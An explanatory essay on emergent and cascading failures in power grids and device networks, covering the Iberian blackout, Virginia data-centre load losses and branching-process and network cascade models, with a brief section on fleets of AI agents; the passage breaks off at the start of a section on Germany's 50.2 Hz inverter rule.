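# Emergent failures in networks of autonomous devices, and what they imply for fleets of AI agents

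## Devices, networks and kinds of failure

An emergent failure is a failure of a whole system that arises from how its parts interact, and it may occur even when every part works as specified. Power grids, factories and homes contain many small computers that can contribute to such failures, because each one measures something, applies a rule and acts without a person in between. On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a high-voltage line in the eastern North American grid. The line's protection cut the current within a fraction of a second, as it should. Automatic switches then re-energised the line several times, in case the fault had gone, and each attempt made the local voltage dip again. Controls at nearby data centres counted the dips and, typically at the third within a minute, moved the buildings onto backup power, as their owners had intended. About 1,500 megawatts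 of demand left the grid, more than most nuclear reactors produce. The grid's operators had not anticipated this, but the grid stayed up, so the case was mild. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the grid's reliability standards. Its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* attributes most of the loss to the interaction between the switching sequence and the counting rule.

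### Industry, the grid and the home

An embedded device is a computer that is built into equipment and senses and acts by fixed rules. Relays, solar inverters and thermostats are all embedded devices, though they operate in different settings.

In industry, the basic unit is the control loop. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes a loop in which a sensor measures a physical property, a controller compares the measurement with a target and works out a correction, and an actuator such as a valve, breaker or motor makes the correction. In a factory, the controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small computer that engineers program for one process. Loops can also be nested, so that a variable in one loop determines the target of another. A separate safety system may monitor the same process and bring it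 to a safe state when a measurement crosses a threshold. A safe state is the condition a device falls back to when it cannot continue, such as switched off or stopped.

Pipelines, railways and power grids cover too much ground for people to run them on site, so their operators use supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) systems to monitor and command equipment remotely. A central server collects readings from field sites, shows them on screens and sends commands back. In one layout that NIST describes, the server polls field devices at fixed intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds. Many field devices can act between polls. A protective relay, for example, usually has local programming that lets it act without instructions from the control centre. The first fault on the line in July 2024 lasted 42 milliseconds, so an operator watching a screen that refreshes every few seconds would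 have learned of it only after it was over.

That relay is a protection device, which disconnects equipment when a measurement passes a set limit. Mechanical protection devices predate computers. A "smart" grid has large numbers of programmable devices added at its edges. Smart meters record consumption and report it over a communications network, and many can cut off a customer's supply on command. Inverters connect solar panels, batteries and modern wind turbines to the grid by converting direct current to alternating current. A conventional generator responds to a disturbance largely through its physical properties, above all the mass of its rotor. An inverter's response comes from its software, as NERC's *An Introduction to Inverter-Based Resources on the Bulk Power System* (2023) explains, and two identical units with different settings may behave quite differently.

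This matters most in the first moments of a disturbance. According to FERC's *Reliability Standards for Frequency and Voltage Protection Settings and Ride-Through* (2025), a rule from the US federal energy regulator, most inverters at large plants can track the state of the grid in milliseconds and react almost at once. Some react by cutting output, pausing or disconnecting. The desired behaviour in a short disturbance is ride-through. Under the definition the rule approves, this means the plant "remains connected and continues to operate through voltage or frequency system disturbances".

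Unlike a relay, a consumer device such as a smart lock, camera or thermostat often keeps only part of its logic on board. The rest runs on the maker's cloud servers, which the device reaches over the internet. A tap on a phone may travel to a distant data centre and back to switch on a lamp in the same room. Office doors can work in a similar way. In the access system that NIST describes, a reader passes a badge's data to a door controller, and the door unlocks only once an access server, in the building or in the cloud, has approved the credential. When the server does not respond, some devices carry on with their last settings and others stop working, depending on their design.

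The settings also differ in who monitors the devices. A refinery has trained operators on shift. A grid has trained operators too, but they do not own the rooftop inverters or the data centres and may not know how the owners have configured them. A home normally has no one monitoring its devices.

### Frequency, voltage and reactive power

Mains electricity alternates at a frequency of 50 cycles a second in Europe and 60 in North America. The frequency is practically the same everywhere on one connected grid. A grid stores very little energy in its wires, so supply has to match demand at every moment. If customers draw more power than the turbines deliver, the difference comes from the energy of the spinning generators, which slow down. As Britain's grid operator, NESO, explains in *What is frequency?*, frequency therefore falls when demand exceeds supply and rises when supply exceeds demand.

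How fast it moves depends on how much rotating mass is on the grid. Just after a sudden imbalance, and before any control has responded, the rate of change is roughly

f₀ × ΔP / (2 × H × S)

where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP the missing (or surplus) power, S the combined rating of the running machines, and H the number of seconds for which their stored motion alone could supply that rating. Take a 50 Hz grid with 30 gigawatts of machines and an H of 4 seconds. If it loses 1.5 gigawatts of generation, the frequency starts to fall at about 0.3 Hz per second. Halve H, for instance by replacing turbines with inverters that contribute no inertia, and it falls twice as fast.

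Grid frequency has to stay within narrow margins. NESO must routinely keep the British grid within 0.5 Hz of 50 Hz and aims for 0.2 Hz. On the continent, the first reserves start to act at a deviation of 0.02 Hz and deliver within 30 seconds, and slower reserves then take over, according to *System frequency*, a page by the German regulator, Bundesnetzagentur. Below 47.5 Hz, plants and networks disconnect, resulting in an outage. If frequency fell from 50 Hz at 0.3 Hz per second, with nothing to slow it, it would reach that level in about eight seconds, which is why the first responses are automatic. One of them is load shedding, in which relays cut off blocks of customers when frequency drops too far, so that the rest of the grid survives. Load shedding is an example of containment, which means any measure that limits how far a failure spreads or how long it lasts.

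Voltage is more local and depends on reactive power. In an alternating-current system, some energy does no lasting work but moves back and forth as magnetic and electric fields build up and collapse in every cycle. Reactive power measures this movement. By convention, equipment that stores energy in magnetic fields, such as a motor or coil, absorbs reactive power, and equipment that stores it in electric fields, such as a capacitor, generates it. According to NESO's *Reactive power services*, absorbing reactive power lowers the nearby voltage, and generating it raises the voltage. Operators have to balance reactive power locally because a surplus in one region does little for a shortage in another.

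A transmission line both generates and absorbs reactive power. Its conductors act as a long capacitor and generate reactive power in proportion to the square of the voltage (ωCV², where C is the line's capacitance and ω is 2π times the frequency). The magnetic field around them absorbs it in proportion to the square of the current (ωLI², where L is the inductance). Because the voltage stays nearly constant while the current follows the load, a heavily loaded line is a net absorber and a lightly loaded one is a net generator, which pushes the voltage up. For a typical 400-kilovolt overhead line, the two effects cancel at around 500 megawatts.

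This is why too little demand can be as much of a problem as too much. NESO observed a high and increasing number of voltage events in Britain in 2025, and lists higher voltage on lightly loaded lines among the effects of lower demand on the transmission grid. In the data-centre incident, frequency rose only to 60.047 Hz because the eastern grid is so large, but local voltage reached 7% above nominal, and operators had to switch out capacitors to bring it down.

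Disconnecting at such times protects equipment. High voltage destroys insulation and electronics, low voltage makes motors overheat or stall, and running off their design speed can damage turbines. So owners set limits, usually a threshold and a time delay, beyond which the device disconnects from the grid. But each disconnection also changes the balance of power, and often of reactive power, for everything that stays connected.

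### Four kinds of failure

Independent failures have separate causes. Suppose a waterworks has a pump and a spare, and each fails to start once in 1,000 attempts. If the causes are unrelated, both fail together once in a million attempts, which is why spares are worth buying. Power grids have the N-1 rule, which requires a grid to survive the loss of any single component. *August 14th Blackout*, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's official investigation of the 2003 North American blackout, gives the loss of a key generator or transmission facility as an example. The rule does not guarantee that the grid will survive a second loss before operators have had time to readjust.

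A common-cause failure is one in which many devices fail together because they share a setting, a service, a flaw or a stimulus. If the two pumps have the same controller with the same bug, and one failure in twenty comes from that bug, both pumps fail together about five times in 100,000 attempts. That is about fifty times as often as before, although neither pump has become less reliable on its own. NERC has analysed large grid disturbances in which inverters failed this way, and considers the older practice of studying one generator at a time increasingly obsolete.

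In a cascade, each failure or disconnection makes the next more likely. Suppose two parallel power lines can each carry 100 megawatts and are each carrying 60. If one drops out, the load on the other rises to 120 megawatts, and its protection device disconnects it.

Emergent failures differ from other kinds in that no single part is clearly at fault. Re-energising a power line after a fault is sensible, because many faults, such as those caused by lightning, clear once the current stops. Counting voltage dips is also sensible if the owner wants to keep computers running and several dips in a row suggest worse to come. The trouble in July 2024 arose because both rules were in use on the same grid. A metastable failure is a kind of emergent failure in which the system's own reaction to an overload sustains it after the trigger is gone.

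One incident can involve several of these kinds of failure. The loss of the data centres was emergent in origin, but it reached 1,500 megawatts through a common cause, because many sites responded to the same stimulus. The blackout of Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 included a cascade of generators disconnecting on high voltage. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, found a combination of factors behind the blackout and no single root cause. The panel also found that many protection settings diverged from the applicable requirements or did not suit the system's needs, so the blackout is not a pure example of sound parts failing in combination.

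### Fleets and AI agents

An AI agent is a system that uses a learned model to choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal. An embedded device follows a rule that an engineer can look up, such as the voltage at which a relay will trip. An agent's response to a given situation results from training on data, so nobody can look it up in the same way.

A fleet is many devices or agents run by one operator, usually with the same software and central services. Robotaxis, which are driverless cars for hire, are the most familiar fleets of AI systems in the physical world; others include delivery drones and warehouse robots. A robotaxi steers and brakes using onboard computers, because a round trip over the mobile network would be too slow and unreliable. The cars in a fleet generally run the same driving software, perhaps a version or two apart. A central service assigns trips, distributes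 maps and updates, and tracks the vehicles' locations. Remote assistance staff answer requests from vehicles or agents that cannot determine how to proceed, for example at a junction closed by roadworks. A car that can neither continue nor get an answer falls back to its safe state, which generally means stopping, at the roadside if possible.

The layout resembles that of a grid or a pipeline, with local controllers that act in fractions of a second, a slower central system that has more information, and a few people who are slower still. Warehouse robots tend to be more centralised, since one computer may plan all their routes. The cars in a fleet also affect one another without exchanging messages, by occupying the same streets, much as devices on a grid do through voltage and frequency.

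Reliability engineers have begun to describe AI agents in the terms they use for device networks. In *Looking Forward*, Xing and Lin (2025) start from cascades in power grids and networked devices, and argue that interacting agents can produce harmful system-level results even when each agent behaves as intended. Their examples include destructive competition over shared resources and feedback loops that amplify small effects. The chapter sets out a research agenda and does not document incidents.

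## How one disconnection causes the next

The blackout of Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 was a cascade driven by rising voltage. Each plant that disconnected pushed the voltage higher, and the higher voltage made other plants disconnect. The ENTSO-E panel calls it the first blackout of this kind in Europe. Bialek (2026) points out in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* that engineers had worried mainly about voltage falling too low and had studied voltage rising too high much less.

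### The Iberian blackout, second by second

The day was mild and mostly sunny, and wind and solar plants produced about 70% of Spain's electricity, mainly in the south-west. To hold the voltage steady, Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, relied on conventional power stations, whose generators can absorb or supply reactive power as the voltage changes. Only ten were doing this on 28 April, according to Bialek. That was fewer than usual because of a fire at one plant, and the replacement did not connect in time. Few of the ten were in the south-west.

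About half an hour before the blackout, power on the grid began to swing. Generators on a shared grid behave rather like weights joined by elastic strings, and a disturbance can set groups of them moving against each other. From 12:03 to 12:08 the swings stayed mostly within Iberia, and investigators traced them to the controls of an inverter-based plant. From 12:19 to 12:22 the generators of Iberia swung against those of eastern Europe, about once every five seconds. Operators in Spain and France followed a joint protocol, reconnecting ten Spanish lines, reducing exports to France and setting the direct-current link between the two countries to carry a constant amount of power. The swings died down and the voltage rose, though at 12:32:00 the 400-kilovolt grid was still below 420 kilovolts.

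Over the next 48 seconds, large wind and solar plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts. Output from smaller ones fell by another 208 megawatts, for reasons the panel could not establish. At 12:32:57 a protection device tripped, or disconnected, a transformer near Granada because the voltage on its 220-kilovolt side was too high. Several wind and solar plants fed the grid through this transformer, so the grid lost their 355 megawatts. The plants had also been absorbing 165 megavars of reactive power, a figure *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) takes from the panel's report. Without that absorption, the voltage stepped up again.

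Nineteen seconds later, at 12:33:16, solar plants near Badajoz producing 727 megawatts disconnected at two substations, about a third of a second apart. The voltage at the first was then 435.4 kilovolts, compared with 417.9 at Granada when the transformer tripped. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* explains that the second reading may already include some effect of the trip. Between 12:33:17 and 12:33:18, another 928 megawatts of wind and solar power disconnected in five provinces, and the voltage rose above 435 kilovolts. Spain had now lost more than 2.5 gigawatts of generation, while no generator in Portugal or France had tripped.

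From then on, the voltage rose sharply in southern Spain and in Portugal, and generators disconnected so fast that frequency fell as well. Generators stay in step because the grid pulls any that lag or lead back towards the rest, and this pull weakened with each plant that disconnected. At 12:33:19, Spain and Portugal began to lose synchronism, as their generators fell out of step with those in the rest of Europe. The lines to Morocco tripped on low frequency at 12:33:20.473. At 12:33:21.535, protection devices disconnected the alternating-current lines to France, which kept the disturbance from spreading north. The direct-current link kept sending power out of Spain until 12:33:23.960, because operators had put it on a constant setting to calm the swings.

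More than 50 million people lost electricity. Portugal had its grid back shortly after midnight and Spain at about four in the morning.

### Why the voltage kept rising

When a plant disconnects, the voltage rises because the plant stops absorbing reactive power and the lines that carried its output become more lightly loaded. Normally other equipment compensates, but in Spain several conditions prevented that.

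The first was that Spanish rules had wind and solar plants run at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in a constant ratio to the active power they delivered, whatever the voltage. At a power factor of 0.98, the ratio is about 0.2. The 500-megawatt reduction before the first trip therefore removed about 100 megavars of absorption when the grid needed more. Albustami and Taha also report that just before the voltage rise, these plants were absorbing 2,300 megavars in the south of Spain, while conventional units were absorbing only 74. The grid there therefore relied mostly on plants that could not respond to the voltage to hold it down, and those plants would disconnect if it went too high.

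The conventional stations did less than planned. Several large generators met their reactive-power target less than 75% of the time, according to *Anatomy of a Blackout*, Power Magazine's summary of the panel's findings. The rules did not define how quickly a generator had to respond, and its owner paid no penalty if it fell short.

Spain also allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts, while the limit in most of Europe is 420. Plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age. The voltage could therefore be within the grid's limits but at, or only a few kilovolts below, the level where many plants could disconnect.

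Some plants disconnected even earlier because their owners had set the protection tighter than the rules required. Others had no time delay, so a brief voltage spike disconnected them. It also mattered where the voltage was measured. At Granada the main grid was at 417.9 kilovolts, which is acceptable anywhere in Europe, but the relay measured the other side of the transformer. The transformer's fixed ratio made the voltage there higher relative to its nominal value, so an operator who looked only at the main grid would have seen no reason for a trip.

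Operators had shunt reactors in reserve, which are large coils that absorb reactive power when connected to the grid. At 12:32 about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was in use. Operators had disconnected some reactors minutes earlier, when the swings made the voltage dip, and they had to decide to reconnect each one and then do it manually. The panel concluded that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds. Bialek notes that about half the reactors in France can connect automatically when voltage rises quickly.

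Rooftop solar systems also disconnected, but grid operators could not see this loss directly. They neither monitor nor control most installations below one megawatt, and when these disconnect, their owners' consumption appears as extra demand. Local networks drew about 317 megawatts more in the minute before the Granada trip. Records from two inverter manufacturers show that rooftop systems tripped as the transmission voltage rose, which explains part of the increase. Appliances that draw more power at higher voltage probably account for some of the rest.

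The measures operators took against the swings had created the conditions for all this. Each was reasonable for the problem they were facing, but it also raised the voltage. Reconnecting a line strengthens the grid and calms oscillations, but it adds another long capacitor and spreads the same current over more conductors. Reducing exports lowers the current further.

Automatic load shedding, the last defence, responds to frequency. It worked as designed in both countries. But disconnecting customers also removed equipment that absorbed reactive power and again reduced the load on the lines, so the voltage rose further. According to Bialek, blocking the load shedding would not have saved the grid either.

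Albustami and Taha reproduced the cascade on a synthetic grid with 2,000 nodes to find out which of these conditions it needed. They placed 26 wind and solar plants at fixed power factor in one region and had them reduce output gradually, as the Spanish plants had done. One plant tripped after 15 seconds, 14 more followed within two seconds, and the region separated from its neighbours 4.1 seconds after the first trip. They then changed one condition at a time. When the same plants regulated voltage instead of holding a fixed power factor, none tripped. When the tripped plants' absorption stayed in place (possible only in a simulation), the fast cascade stopped after five plants, although the region still separated much later through a growing oscillation.

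This is good evidence for the mechanism but weak evidence about how likely the blackout was, because the simulated grid is not a model of Iberia and the researchers had to stress it heavily. In a milder version, none of 57 simulations ended in separation. The voltage rise also remains partly unexplained. Voltage at Granada rose by 16 to 17 kilovolts in about a minute, but the panel's static models reproduce only three or four kilovolts of that. Many individual trips are also unexplained because the owners had no fault records.

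### Were renewables to blame?

Carbon Brief's *What we do – and do not – know about the blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2025) observed that many media outlets blamed renewable energy within days of the blackout, when very little data was available. According to Maturana and Blackburn (2026), the blackout also raised doubts about Spain's plan to close its nuclear power stations, but the government and some experts rejected those doubts.

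The panel states that "the key phenomenon in the incident was the non-effectiveness of voltage control", as quoted in the UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026). It also tested the claim that a grid with so many inverters had too little inertia. When it simulated the event with much higher inertia, Iberia still lost synchronism.

Wind and solar plants can control voltage through their inverters, contrary to the other explanation of Spain's collapse. In Portugal, plants above one megawatt do so, and the country had no voltage problem under similar conditions that day until Spain's collapse reached it. Spanish plants did not help because the rules did not require them to. UKERC notes that Red Eléctrica had already identified this gap and was waiting for regulators to approve new rules.

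Bialek's more careful criticism seems right. Spain concentrated on building renewables and paid less attention to changing how it ran the grid. Conventional generators had routinely controlled voltage, and as inverters replaced them, somebody had to arrange for the inverters to take over that job. In that sense the growth of renewables mattered, but the failure lay in the rules and settings. Spain began authorising renewable plants to control voltage in October 2025. In April 2026 its competition and energy regulator, CNMC, opened investigations into Red Eléctrica and the large power companies. The investigations had produced no results by August.

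### Cascades as branching processes

The Iberian story depends on many details of voltage. A branching process leaves nearly all of them out and keeps only the fact that failures cause further failures. Suppose that each failure directly causes λ others on average. One initial failure then leads to an average of λ failures in the next round, λ² in the round after that, and so on. If λ is below 1, the expected total is

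1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … = 1 / (1 − λ)

and for n initial failures it is n / (1 − λ). With λ = 0.5, one failure becomes two on average. With λ = 0.9 it becomes ten, and with λ = 0.99 a hundred. Raising λ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes each failure only 10% more contagious, yet the average cascade becomes ten times as large. If λ is above 1, there is some chance that the cascade never dies out until it runs out of things to disconnect.

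The average hides most of the danger, because few cascades are close to it. If the number of direct consequences of each failure follows a Poisson distribution (the usual assumption when there are many small and independent chances), the probability that one failure grows to a total of exactly k is

P(k) = e^(−λk) (λk)^(k−1) / k!

The table compares three values of λ on this basis.

| λ | Average total | Cascades that stop at one or two failures | Cascades that reach 100 or more |
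|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 79% | about 2 in 100 billion |
| 0.9 | 10 | 56% | 1.7% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 51% | 7% |

Even at λ = 0.99, about half of all cascades stop at one or two failures, and the average of 100 comes from a small number of very large ones. Someone who watched a dozen small incidents on such a grid could easily conclude that it contains failures well.

Distributions like this are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large events are rare but much more common than in a bell curve. When λ is well below 1, each round is clearly smaller than the last and the cascade soon fades. When λ is near 1, each round is about as large as the last, so the number of failures per round drifts up and down by chance and may take a long time to reach zero. P(k) then falls only as k^(−3/2), a power law. In that range, cascades of at least 1,000 failures are about a third as common as cascades of at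 least 100. The power law holds up to about 2/(1 − λ)² failures, beyond which probabilities drop quickly. That limit is about 200 failures for λ = 0.9 and 20,000 for λ = 0.99.

Real blackouts show a similar pattern. Studies of large North American blackouts found that their sizes follow a power law, according to *Robustness of Power-law Behavior in Cascading Failure Models* (2016). *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020) discusses the conjecture that grids drive themselves towards λ = 1, but notes that nobody has a clear account of how this would happen. A power law in the data is also weaker evidence than it looks, since other processes can produce one.

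The model can be extended to failures of different kinds, and *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) applies this extension to power grids. A table of averages replaces the single λ, and the cascade is certain to die out only if the table's largest eigenvalue (roughly, the cascade's overall growth factor per round) is at most 1. For example, the trip of a large solar plant might cause on average 0.5 further trips of large plants and 0.6 trips of rooftop clusters, while the trip of a rooftop cluster causes 0.6 trips of large plants and 0.5 of other rooftop clusters. An engineer who studied either kind alone would find λ = 0.5 and conclude that the cascade would die out, but together the failures grow by a factor of 1.1 per round. Spain's operators were in a comparable position with rooftop systems they could not see.

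However, a constant λ fits the Iberian blackout badly. The second group of trips removed about twice as many megawatts as the first, and the third about 1.3 times as many as the second, while the interval between groups shrank from 19 seconds to about one. Each trip left the remaining plants closer to their limits, so later failures were more likely to cause others. A λ estimated from ordinary days would have been much too low for those two minutes.

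### Cascades as shifting loads

A second family of models includes the network itself. Motter and Lai (2002), in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, start with nodes joined by links and assume that every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of something, such as power or data, along the shortest path between them. The load L on a node is the number of shortest paths that run through it. Its capacity is

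C = (1 + α) L

where L is the load at the start and α is the spare margin. The simulation removes one node and recalculates the shortest paths. Any node whose load now exceeds its capacity fails, the paths change again, and this repeats until no node is overloaded. A node with 100 paths and a margin of 0.2, for example, can carry 120. If the loss of a neighbour sends 30 more paths its way, it fails and passes its own 130 on to others.

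The results depend on how unevenly the network spreads its load. Motter and Lai generated networks of about 5,000 nodes in which a few nodes had very many links. Removing the most heavily loaded node at α = 0.2 disconnected more than 3,000 others. Even at α = 1, with every node at twice its required capacity, the largest connected part shrank by more than 20%. Removing a random node usually had little effect, because most nodes carry little load. Networks in which every node had three links had no cascades, even at α = 0.05. On a map of the western US grid with 4,941 nodes, losing one heavily loaded node cut the largest connected part to less than half its original size, with α as high as 1.

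That last result assumes that power takes only the shortest path, but electricity divides among all available paths according to their reactance (opposition to alternating current). If two lines join the same two cities and one has half the reactance of the other, the lower-reactance line carries two-thirds of the power and the other carries one-third. Losing the higher-reactance line raises the load on the remaining line by half, which may be enough to trip it. In a shortest-path model, the lower-reactance line carries everything from the start, so losing the other changes nothing.

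Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, simulated random failures and deliberate attacks on power networks and compared three measures of the damage. The first two, the typical path length between nodes and the loss of connections, used only the map of connections. The third was the blackout size from a model of cascading failure. The measures agreed on some overall trends but correlated only mildly across individual simulations. Hines and colleagues concluded that relying on the map alone can be misleading. A model based only on the map may still show in general why uneven networks are fragile, but it is a poor guide to which substation a grid operator should reinforce.

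The Iberian blackout fits load-based models even less well, because voltage caused the early trips while the lines were carrying less and less power. Motter's follow-up paper, *Cascade control and defense in complex networks*, showed that deliberately removing further nodes and links right after the first failure can greatly shrink a cascade of overloads. In Spain, removing load raised the voltage and made the failure worse, so a remedy for one kind of cascade can worsen another.

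Grid engineers use models that calculate the actual flows and voltages. The fastest kind calculates the steady state after each possible loss on a list, and operators use it to check the N-1 rule. Dynamic simulation follows generators, controls and relays through time. It is slow, and it can reproduce an event like the Iberian one only if someone has entered the relay settings. Cascade studies simulate long sequences of outages, but most include mainly the relays on lines, which were not the ones that mattered in Spain.

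Albustami and Taha propose something in between. For each pair of plants they estimate how much of one plant's remaining safety margin the other's trip would use up. In simplified form,

K = S × Q / h

where Q is the reactive power that the tripping plant was absorbing, S is the voltage rise that each lost megavar causes at the other plant's relay, and h is the gap between the present voltage at that relay and its trip setting. If a trip raises the voltage by 4 kilovolts at a relay with 5 kilovolts to spare, K is 0.8 and the plant stays on. A second trip of the same size brings the sum to 1.6, and the plant disconnects unless its relay has a time delay and the voltage falls back before the delay runs out. K plays a role similar to that of λ, but it comes from the physics of the grid and grows as the margin shrinks. In tests on four standard grids, no plant that the method had certified as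 safe tripped in the detailed simulation within the one-second test window. It predicted the first trip well and too many of the later ones, partly because it adds up the effects of successive trips as though they all happened at the same moment.

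## How identical settings make devices react together

The plants in Spain pushed one another past their limits. Devices with identical settings can disconnect together even without this interaction, because they all measure the same disturbance and apply the same rule. The data-centre incident in northern Virginia on 10 July 2024 shows this unusually clearly because NERC's review gives the time of every voltage dip to the millisecond.

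### Six voltage dips in 82 seconds

The lightning arrester had failed permanently, so every attempt to re-energise the line, known as automatic reclosing, fed the same short circuit again. The switches at both ends first reclosed together, half a second after the original fault, and then those at each end reclosed twice more independently.

| Dip | Cause | Seconds after the first dip | Duration (milliseconds) |
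|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arrester fails | 0 | 42 |
| 2 | First reclosing, both ends | 0.5 | 66 |
| 3 | Second reclosing, end A | 15.9 | 58 |
| 4 | Second reclosing, end B | 21.3 | 50 |
| 5 | Third reclosing, end A | 76.2 | 66 |
| 6 | Third reclosing, end B | 81.7 | 59 |

Voltage nearby fell to between 25% and 40% of normal during the faults. The six dips lasted only about a third of a second in total, but computers cannot tolerate even that, so data centres have uninterruptible power supplies (UPSs), which take over the instant grid power is disrupted.

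NERC found three main patterns. Most UPSs run the computers on batteries during a dip and return them to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers, so the grid loses the load only briefly. Rotary UPSs use a flywheel and start a diesel engine at once, and someone usually has to switch the load back by hand. In the third pattern, a counter moves the site to backup power after a set number of dips, typically three within a minute, and the site stays there until staff reconnect it. Owners can add these counters to various UPS designs. The National Laboratory of the Rockies, a US government laboratory, reports that many data centres use them, and that a dip counts if the voltage falls below roughly 70–80% of normal. All six dips in Virginia were far deeper than that.

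The counters reached three at the third dip, 15.9 seconds after the first. About 1,260 of the 1,500 megawatts left the grid at that moment and stayed off for hours. NERC's text places the loss at the third reclosing attempt, but according to the labels in its table, the third dip was the second attempt at one end of the line. Large UPS units typically supply 2 to 5 megawatts each, so this loss corresponds to several hundred of them acting together.

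The timestamps also show that the exact settings determined whether and when the counters acted. Counters set to four dips in a minute would have acted five seconds later. Counters set to five dips in a minute would not have acted at all, because no 60-second stretch contained more than four. Counters set to three dips in 15 seconds would not have acted either, because the closest three dips spanned 15.9 seconds.

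A shared threshold can have a similar effect without a counter. *NERC Lessons Learned / Incident Reviews* (Wharton, 2026) summarises 26 cases in Texas in which cryptocurrency mines dropped load after an ordinary line fault. These sites generally have no backup power, and their machines disconnected when voltage fell to about 70% of normal. The sites lost between 17% and 95% of their load, partly because the transformers between the grid and the machines affect how far voltage drops at the machines. Even devices with the same threshold therefore do not always respond together.

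### The repeat in July 2026

Two years later it happened again in the same part of Virginia, with a loss two and a half times as large. At 07:56 on 22 July 2026, a conductor pulled out of its fitting on a 230-kilovolt line, apparently because badly tightened bolts had made the joint overheat. The line's protection worked correctly. About 3,800 megawatts of data-centre load moved to backup power, the largest such loss that PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, has experienced. Henry, in *Large Load Risk*, puts the figure at roughly 3,000 megawatts, close to the size of the first wave alone.

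Wharton's *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (2026) presents preliminary findings from PJM and the local utility, Dominion. According to Dominion's log, the line tripped at 07:56:09, reclosed and immediately tripped again, then reclosed 16, 21, 76 and 81 seconds after the first trip. Rounded to the nearest second, these intervals are almost identical to those in 2024. The log records a loss of 2,970 megawatts at 24 seconds, shortly after the third and fourth dips.

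That timing fits counters set to three dips, but it does not prove that they caused the loss. PJM attributes the loss only to how the sites handle voltage disturbances. Unlike in 2024, customers brought their load back within 30 minutes.

According to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event*, the first data centres to disconnect raised the voltage, and the high voltage made data centres with another 1,099 megawatts disconnect in a second wave. If so, a common-cause failure started a short cascade of the same kind as the one in Spain. However, the records are not yet consistent. Dominion logs the second wave at 07:57:40, ten seconds after the last reclosing, so a further voltage dip may have contributed. PJM's measurements show demand already down by 3,779 megawatts at 07:56:45, almost a minute earlier. The two waves also add up to slightly more than the net loss,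 perhaps because some load had returned in between.

Frequency rose to 60.092 Hz, and PJM brought the imbalance back within its limits in nine minutes. The grid coped well, but it could have lost more load. The two clusters of data centres involved can together draw up to about 6,400 megawatts, although they may not peak at the same time.

### Why large numbers do not help

Having many customers normally makes electricity demand easier for grid planners to predict. Each household's demand is erratic, but the variations largely cancel out across a million households because some switch a kettle on while others switch one off. This averaging works only if customers act independently.

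Suppose each of N devices draws power with a standard deviation σ, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means always moving together. The variance of the total is the sum of N individual variances plus a covariance of ρσ² for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs:

Var(total) = Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ² = Nσ²[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

A group of 10,000 electric heaters of 2 kilowatts, each on 20% of the time, draws 4 megawatts on average. The draw of a single heater has a standard deviation of 2 × √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.8 kilowatts. If the heaters are independent, the total has a standard deviation of 0.8 × √10,000 = 80 kilowatts, or 2% of the average. If the correlation between each pair of heaters is ρ = 0.1, the standard deviation of the total is about 2.5 megawatts, or 63% of the average.

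| Correlation ρ | Standard deviation of the total | Equivalent number of independent devices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 kW | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 265 kW | 909 |
| 0.01 | 804 kW | 99 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 MW | 10 |
| 1 | 8 MW | 1 |

The last column, N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ], is the number of independent devices whose total would vary as much relative to its average. With ρ = 0.1, the 10,000 heaters vary as much as ten independent ones. Adding more heaters would barely help, because this number can never exceed 1/ρ. Even ρ = 0.001, too small to notice by comparing two heaters, makes the variation more than three times what it would be if the 10,000 heaters were independent.

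A standard deviation gives little information about how the variation is spread over time, though. A correlation of 0.1 could come from weather that makes all the heaters run slightly more on some days. It could also come from a shared signal that turns every heater on for 35 minutes a day and leaves each one to run independently for 18% of the remaining time. With the signal, each heater would still be on 20% of the time overall, and the total would still have a standard deviation of 2.5 megawatts. But demand would stay near 3.6 megawatts for most of the day and jump to 20 during those 35 minutes.

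The data centres resemble the second pattern. On an ordinary day, the backup systems at different sites do nothing, and their records show no correlation. When voltage dips, the systems with the same counter become almost perfectly correlated. Estimating ρ from normal operation would therefore give a low value that doesn't hold during a dip, when correlation matters. Checking the systems' settings would be more informative.

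### Thermostats on the same schedule

A shared schedule can synchronise devices as effectively as a fault can. Smart thermostats usually come with a default schedule that lets the house cool overnight and warms it again early in the morning, and many owners never change it. In *Unintended consequences of smart thermostats in the transition to electrified heating* (*Applied Energy*, 2022), Lee and Zhang found that these defaults make many homes start heating at the same time before dawn, which creates a peak in electricity demand.

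In a house at a steady temperature, the heating switches on and off, and different houses are at different points in the cycle. After a cool night, every house is below its new target when the schedule changes, so all the heating runs without a break until the houses are warm. Suppose 1,000 homes have heat pumps that each draw 3 kilowatts and normally run 40% of the time, so that together they draw about 1.2 megawatts. If they all start warming the houses at six o'clock, they draw 3 megawatts.

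Each owner uses less energy over the day, so the thermostat works well for them. But the grid has to supply a higher peak, which in winter comes before solar panels produce anything. The problem is mostly in the future, because a gas boiler that starts at six hardly affects the electricity grid, and it grows as heat pumps replace boilers. Unlike the data-centre losses, this peak recurs daily and operators can forecast it, but they still need enough power stations and lines to meet it.

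### Germany's 50.2 Hz problem

In the 2000s, German connection rules gave solar inverters on local networks a shared setting, requiring them to disconnect as soon as frequency exceeded 50.2 Hz. While there were few small generators, switching them off was a simple and safe response to a surplus of power.

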